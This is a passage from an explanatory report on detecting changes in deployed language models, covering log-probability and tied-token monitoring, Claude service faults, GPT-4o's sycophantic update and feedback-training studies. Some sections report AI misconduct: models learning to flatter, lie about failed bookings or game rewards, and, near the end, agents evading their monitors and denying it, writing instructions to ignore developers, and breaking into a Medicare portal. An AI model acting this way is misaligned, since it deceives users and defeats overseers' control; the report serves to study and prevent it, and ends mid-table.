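To compare the methods, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. They trained some copies a little further, deleted parameters from others, and added random noise to the rest. AUC here is the probability that a method finds a larger difference for an altered copy than for an unaltered one.

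| Method | AUC | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | About 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing with 25 prompts | 0.670 | About 49,000 | $146 |
| Log probabilities with one prompt | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at the price of GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Each test compares ten responses per prompt from before a change with ten from after it.

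Log probabilities scored slightly higher than the benchmark on this overall score, a difference that could be due to chance, but they cost more than 2,000 times less to use. They also reliably detected the removal of one parameter in 1,024, while the benchmark needed one in 16 to be removed and model equality testing needed half. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the parameters far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

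Model equality testing did worse than the benchmark here, partly because it used fewer tokens. It also compared answers generated with a lot of deliberate randomness, which can hide a small change. In principle, though, it can detect changes that don't affect the benchmark score.

### What hourly checks found

Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models to developers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models.

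The study used a much stricter threshold than the example above. It compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This threshold avoids many false alarms, but the study probably missed smaller changes. It would also miss a gradual change, because each day would look much like the one before. Tencent's minutes-old baseline for its recommender has the same weakness. A tester could look for slow drift by keeping a reference from months earlier.

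Endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined observation. The other endpoints had 36 in about 33 years, roughly ten times the rate. Most of these other endpoints belonged to companies that host other developers' open-weight models. A host can compress an open-weight model or change the software that runs it, even if a software developer chose the model because its parameters are public and fixed.

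The researchers could not confirm what had happened. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 alarms probably mattered little to users. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

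### Services that give no log probabilities

This method needs log probabilities, which few services offer. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the first token of the answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, and near zero it almost always picks the likeliest one. For two tokens A and B,

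probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

where the gap is the difference between the scores that the model gives A and B before converting them into probabilities. Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.01:

| Gap before and after the update | Probability of A at temperature 1 | Probability of A at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 50% → 50.25% | 50% → 99.995% |
| 1 and 1.01 | 73.1% → 73.3% | About 100% both times |

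At normal temperature, a tester would need a huge number of answers to notice either change. Near zero, the update changes the answers from an even split between A and B to almost all A, but only if the two were tied beforehand. More generally, it has been proved that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes ever easier to detect with a tied prompt and ever harder with any other.

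Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, so ties occur often enough to be useful. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose answers differ. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then save 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. For each later check, they send each of the five prompts three more times.

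When two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model has a 2 × (½)³ = 25% chance of giving the same answer all three times. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If every prompt suddenly produces only one answer, the model has very probably changed.

On altered copies of nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. This is about 15 times the cost of tracking log probabilities, because each check sends 15 requests instead of one. Setting the temperature to zero improved model equality testing, but that method still cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

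The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public change log of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A developer who had requested the older model by its full name, including the version number, would have received answers from the newer one without changing any code.

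### Developer endpoints and consumer apps

A retrained model can set off an alarm, but so can new chips or new software on the servers, and the alarm doesn't show which of these caused it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that any systematic change can affect people's work and that providers should disclose it. But someone worried that a chatbot has become more manipulative would have to investigate many alarms that have nothing to do with manipulation.

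Providers can also make monitoring harder. A provider that recognised the prompt "x" could keep its answer to that prompt constant while changing everything else, though being caught would damage its reputation. Some obstacles may be unintentional. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible on OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own service still allowed them. Two endpoints in the 2026 study hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token of its output.

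The biggest limitation is that these tests use developer endpoints, while most people use an app. The app adds a system prompt, may add memories of the user's earlier conversations, and can assign users to different test groups. In 2025 the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Log-probability tracking can detect a new system prompt, but only at an endpoint that uses that prompt.

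An app can also send different questions to different models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's apps screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If the software flagged a prompt, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Stricter screening would have given more users the weaker model's answers, but a monitor that sent only the letter "x" would not have detected the change.

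### The faults in Claude

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of problems that users noticed before the company could explain them. In 2025 the faults were in the systems that run its models, and in 2026 they were in its programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

| Cause | Affected | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
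| Wrong server setting that corrupted answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | August and September 2025 | Almost 2 weeks |
| Less reasoning by default | Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning deleted again and again | Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
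| System prompt that limited the length of answers | Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that misdirected requests peaked at 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

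Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can miss the problem. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. In its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. By contrast, Facebook's own staff noticed the surge in misinformation when the company's demotions failed in 2021.

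Outside monitoring might not have caught the misdirected requests either. Suppose a monitor could have read Claude's log probabilities, and the wrong servers shifted them by 1.0. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misdirected, the average would have moved by only 0.16, far below the threshold that Chauvin and colleagues used in their hourly checks. Anthropic could run such a test on each group of servers separately, which would show the full shift of 1.0.

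Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints. The programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company seemed to have no unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one part of a program, for the faulty code. Unit tests would suit the compiler fault better than a test of the whole chatbot, because a calculation has a definite right answer and the model's later recovery cannot mask an error.

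The 2026 problems led to about six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model's parameters and the developer service had not changed, so checks on that service would not have detected the problems.

Anthropic announced the first of these changes, a reduction in the default amount of reasoning, inside the product. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company made the change because the tool sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company also made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and complaints continued until Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic knew what it had changed and roughly what the effect would be, but it misjudged what users preferred.

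A programming error caused the reasoning to be deleted. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The error passed code reviews and automated tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how the tool displayed reasoning also made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after it began investigating.

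The system prompt told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. When users complained, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%. A drop of that size is hard to find. If a model solves about 70% of tasks and the drop is three percentage points, the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests gives

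16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700 tasks for each version of the prompt

Testers can manage with fewer if they give both versions the same tasks, but a quick check of a hundred would usually miss it.

Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce changes more gradually when they might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because some employees had been using a version for testing new features.

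## Language models adjusted with user feedback: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear whether or not it is true or good for them. The problem came from training, partly because OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users liked, whereas the faults in Claude came from the servers, software and settings around the model.

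### What the update changed

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each involved a new round of fine-tuning, or post-training. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

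The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. A user describes a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60, but the chance of a thumbs-up is 50% for the frank answer and 90% for the flattering one. The total reward is

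reward = main score + (weight of approval × probability of a thumbs-up)

| Weight of approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

If two changes each add 0.3 to the weight, the frank answer still wins when engineers test either change alone, but it loses when they release both.

The formula resembles the one that ranks a feed, and a thumbs-up, like other engagement, is only a proxy for the user's interest. It shows that an answer pleased someone at the time, but not whether the business later failed. But training changes what the model writes, whereas a feed can only promote existing posts.

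### Why the tests did not stop the release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

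OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good, but the ones it required before a release did not measure sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The only warning came from people who had talked with the model. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results. Managers released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

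The A/B test probably measured accurately what it was designed to measure. People did like HH, at least on average, and the flattery moved OpenAI's measures in the direction the company wanted. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

That may not be enough. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use it again. If people act on these stated intentions, a longer A/B test would favour the flattering model too. OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use meant happier users. In a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute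 of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

### The withdrawal

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
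| Monday 28 | Began restoring an earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 | Completed the restoration |

Users noticed the flattery right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on X that the update improved the model's "intelligence and personality". The company later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed. In a forum thread about OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model".

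OpenAI finished withdrawing the GPT-4o update about five days after the release began. Facebook took 14 months to stop rewarding angry reactions after employees proposed the change. OpenAI could return to a recent version, and the flattery was obvious in single conversations, whereas Facebook's staff had to compare reactions across many posts to find the harm.

The five days cover only the most extreme version, however. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG remained the default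 until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so a milder form of the problem lasted for more than four months. OpenAI publicly called GG only an "earlier" or "previous" version, so users could not tell how far back they had gone.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but without a comparison group they can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused or which version made things worse.

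### Experiments with feedback training

Meta has measured the effects of training a chatbot to win users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI users would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

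| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. At the highest weight, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to people who had not finished. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers, compared with about 20,800 extra answers containing "bye" from the same model. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals.

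Han and colleagues could see the farewells by reading the answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied behaviour that would be harder to notice. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model and had other language models play the users and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations they trained the model on the feedback, then repeated the process until approval stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

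- A user who wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, asks a chatbot therapist for support. The model learned to encourage it.
- A booking tool fails without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- A user asks a political question. The model learned to agree with even extreme opinions.

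Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the team reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sound advice. It still did this when the background information no longer said that the users were gullible.

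The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

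Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. Their results show that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The difficulty of detection is realistic, though. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain none of them about half the time:

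(1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Later work with human participants supports part of the argument. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while following a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated GPT-4o as helpful. The manipulation came from instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback training would produce it, but it does suggest that users' ratings would do little to prevent it.

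### What OpenAI changed, and later scores

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

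The most important promise is to act on testers' doubts, because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. But the commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own figures for the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI updated GPT-4o often, so the 14.5% applies to only one of several models with that name.

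Sycophancy can still be common on particular subjects. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these subjects as exceptions. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the companies examined different conversations. Single-question tests may also miss sycophancy that develops during a conversation. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat earth, then accepted it after several rounds of pushback. The university says companies have made substantial changes since that study.

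### How close language models are to online training

GPT-4o's updates were frequent releases of fixed models. OpenAI trained, tested and released each version, and could restore the previous one. With online training, by contrast, as in ByteDance's Monolith, most of the model's states are lost without a record. Most language models are still, in the words of *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), "deployed as a static artifact". OpenAI still documents its models as fixed versions. Its safety report on GPT-6 Astra compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, which is possible because both are fixed.

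Meta has updated the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. For each new version, the team drew on recent conversations, trained reward models to predict which answers people would find engaging, and ran a seven-day A/B test. The best versions raised engagement per active user by up to 19.4%.

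Fresh data matters when adjusting language models with user feedback for much the same reason it matters in recommender systems. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time in that month's data but only 57.2% of the time in October's, where guessing would give 50%.

The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, but version 12 overused emojis and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. This check can catch a model that exploits the reward model and becomes less engaging, but it would not catch flattery that users enjoy. Nie and colleagues include no measure of sycophancy in their list of most important quality measures, and they count a rise in answers with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement.

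Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has come much closer to online training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns programmers' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, runs automatic tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In the seven days of one of Meta's A/B tests, Cursor could therefore release 33 new versions, too many to test each for a week. But each version stays fixed while in use, so the company could save them all and compare them later.

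In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to avoid bad scores in two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks that it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Staff monitoring the model noticed that it was editing less and corrected the reward.

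Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done. This is more convincing for programming than for personal advice, since broken code eventually fails, while someone who receives bad advice may never find out. Even in programming, the argument depends on how long the company waits before it counts an answer as good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar system that anyone can build, in which the reward depends on whether a programmer accepts a suggestion within ten seconds, which is usually too soon to know whether the code works.

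## What carries over to language models and what does not

Most language models change less often than feeds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, while ByteDance's Monolith sends new parameters to its serving machines about once a minute. That suggests a hopeful argument:

1. Companies changed their feeds constantly, and no version numbers recorded the changes.
2. Staff and outside researchers still managed to measure some of the harm.
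3. Companies reversed some harmful changes at little cost.
4. Constant change therefore does not prevent correction, and language models should be easier to correct because they change less often.

Several writers who compare social media with AI support parts of this argument. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two on 21 features and finds 12 in common, including personalisation and decisions that outsiders can't inspect. Appel thinks the remaining differences are mostly matters of degree for regulators, and recommends audits and researcher access like those for social media. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) asks whether AI developers could learn much faster the safety lessons that took platforms decades. Sigerson and colleagues note that when a company adjusts a chatbot's model or system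 prompt, predicting the long-term effects from a short test may be a similar problem.

Others treat the same history as a warning. In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Napoli and Adi (2025) identify missteps in social media governance that they think bear directly on generative AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and must act on AI before the risks become real (quoted in Tech Policy Press).

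### How far the precedent goes

Feeds change constantly, and the evidence that people could measure the resulting harm is good but narrow. Facebook's data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation and could then change a weight that colleagues had set by hand. Faddoul and colleagues tracked conspiracy videos on YouTube as the company carried out a policy it had announced. Both cases involved a change that someone had deliberately made. None of the best-documented successes involves harm from retraining alone, which is the kind of harm most like what could happen to a language model that a company keeps adjusting with user feedback.

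People also found only the harms they had thought to look for. For example, OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed them.

The reversals had little effect on user activity, partly because companies preferred changes that did not drive users away. Facebook's users stayed as active as before when angry reactions stopped counting, and even that change came 14 months after employees proposed it. When a model that demoted posts "bad for the world" made people open the app less often, Facebook chose a weaker version. The public learned about these decisions mainly from leaked documents. This history shows that a company can correct a system that changes continuously, but it gives little reason to expect a quick correction or one that loses the company users.

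The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and expects the company to face similar commercial pressure. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, Hitzig recalls that Facebook once promised its users votes on policy changes and later abolished the votes. OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig thinks the first advertisements will probably follow this rule but worries about later ones. The tests also narrow a difference that Appel listed in 2024, when social media companies relied mostly on advertising and the leading chatbot companies mostly on subscriptions.

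One of Hitzig's proposals is a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority to decide which policy changes count as material and what the company tells users. A board with the same power over model updates would fix a weakness in the current rules, which mostly let the developer decide whether a change is large enough to report.

### Rerunning a saved model

The hopeful argument has better support from a technical difference. A company that has kept January's language model can give it June's questions, whereas nobody can put an old feed back together with the posts and users it had. With invented figures for the share of answers that flatter the user, the results might be:

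| | January's questions | June's questions |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| June's model | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Flattery rose from 2.0% to 3.6% after the model changed. The new model flatters a fifth more than the old one on both the old and new sets of questions, and the rest of the rise comes from a change in what people asked. Separating the two causes requires results for both models on both sets of questions. Auditors of YouTube and TikTok could never get all four of the equivalent results for those platforms' recommender systems.

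Storage space is not an obstacle to keeping every release. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so even 33 releases a week, the pace that Cursor's five-hour cycle allows, would need only 66 terabytes a week. The company must also keep the system prompt, the settings, the tools and the software that ran the model, because the faults in Claude showed that any of these can change the model's answers.

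Replaying stored messages through an old model works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the model's first answer. If the old model answers differently, the stored second message may no longer make sense. Another model could play the user, but the result would depend on how well that model imitates people. Replay also can't show whether people come to rely on a chatbot too much, since observing that takes real users and time.

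Agents, models that carry out tasks by using software and websites, are even harder to replay. A website may have changed since the agent visited it, and testers can't responsibly let an agent repeat an attack on a real site. They would need a replica of the site as it was when the agent first visited.

Outsiders can do all this for open-weight models, but for other models only while the provider still offers the old version.

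### Private conversations

Faddoul and colleagues could count conspiracy videos because anyone could open the same videos on YouTube. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else reads it. Appel notes that people can often see when a platform has removed a post, while a chatbot's moderation mostly happens before an answer appears. Someone who gets a vague answer can't tell whether the model has become more cautious or could never have given a fuller one.

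People also tell chatbots things they would not post. DT Next's text of the Hitzig essay mentions medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* warns that people will treat an AI assistant as a friend and mistakenly trust its discretion. Appel mentions data donation as one way to study generative AI, but people with the most sensitive conversations are probably the least willing to donate them, and a harmful update may do the most damage in those conversations.

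For some questions, however, chatbots are easier to study than feeds. An auditor of YouTube had to build up a viewing history before the recommendations were informative, but anyone can ask a public chatbot a question and read the answer. Outsiders can learn how the chatbot responds to a given question, but not how many people ask that question or how it responds to someone after weeks of conversation. Even identical YouTube accounts got different recommendations, so the difference Appel describes between the randomness of language models and the "deterministic" algorithms of social media is smaller than it sounds.

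### How many conversations a holdout needs

A company can search its own logs and compare users of an updated model with a holdout group that keeps the old one. The comparison works better for chatbots than for feeds in one respect, because a chatbot doesn't connect its users with each other. On a feed, people in the holdout can see posts that others wrote to suit the new system.

The difficulty is that serious harm is rare. To detect a rise in the share of harmful conversations from p₁ to p₂, the company needs about

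conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1 to 1.5 harmful conversations in 10,000,

7.84 × 0.00025 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 784,000

The same 50% rise in rarer harms takes far more conversations:

| Rise in the harm | Conversations per group | Expected harmful conversations in the two groups |
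|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 | 78 and 118 |
| From 1 to 1.5 in a million | 78 million | 78 and 118 |
| From 1 to 1.5 in 100 million | 7.8 billion | 78 and 118 |

Hitzig puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. If each had one conversation a week and OpenAI enrolled them all, it could collect the data for the top row in less than an hour and for the bottom row in about 20 weeks. Outsiders can't enroll nearly as many people. The 9,386 people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would each have to donate 167 conversations to supply enough data for even the top row.

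The real requirement is higher, because the formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one troubled user may have hundreds of harmful ones. Software must also find the harmful conversations. If it catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, each group in the top row will contain about 784 false alarms, far more than the real cases. The company would then need either about 7 million conversations per group or staff to read the roughly 1,760 flagged ones. Users may reasonably regard having staff read their conversations as an invasion of privacy.

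The last column of the table matters most for serious harms. A holdout needs almost 200 cases of a harm to reliably show a 50% rise in it, however rare the harm is. A company might accept that many cases of flattering answers, but not of suicides or break-ins.

The company can instead test the model before release in situations designed to provoke the harm. If the old version misbehaves in 10% of such tests and the new one in 15%, about 680 tests of each version are enough to detect the difference. The company could also count warning signs that are more common than the harm, such as agents looking for passwords they have no permission to use. Tests are much faster than a holdout and hurt nobody, but their results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there.

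### Agents, tests and internal models

Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. A language model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, whereas a recommender platform could treat auditors' accounts differently from ordinary ones only if its engineers arranged it.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures give reason to take seriously the possibility that models act differently in tests. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitor while copying code on 6 October, then told the programmer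 that it had not. OpenAI could not determine whether the agents in this and a similar case had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The incidents show that a company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, though they don't prove that the models act differently in tests. Log-probability tracking doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it can't show whether a model has become more dangerous.

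A single action by an agent can also do serious damage, whereas most of the harm researchers studied in feeds built up over many views. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a case from 19 June in which OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The break-in happened between about four and five in the morning. Monthly tests and year-long holdouts do not protect against such an event.

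Limits on what agents can access are more useful here. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

Late detection can also make the behaviour more common. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The model that graded the agent's work marked some of its answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. The feedback loop at YouTube Music was a milder version of this problem.

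Unlike feeds, agents often write down their reasoning, which helps investigators. In OpenAI's logs, for example, one agent questioned whether it had permission to spend cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found.

But outsiders can't read those logs, and they can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Anyone could open a YouTube account, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had no public version to examine and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Evaluators inside companies could test such agents if their agreements allowed it. Everyone else depends on traces that agents leave outside the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The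 researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. If the agents had written to a private site, the researchers would probably have found nothing.

### Whether companies now report harm faster

OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, and Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. The most recent ones came out faster:

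| Incident in 2026 | Date | First report to the victim or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
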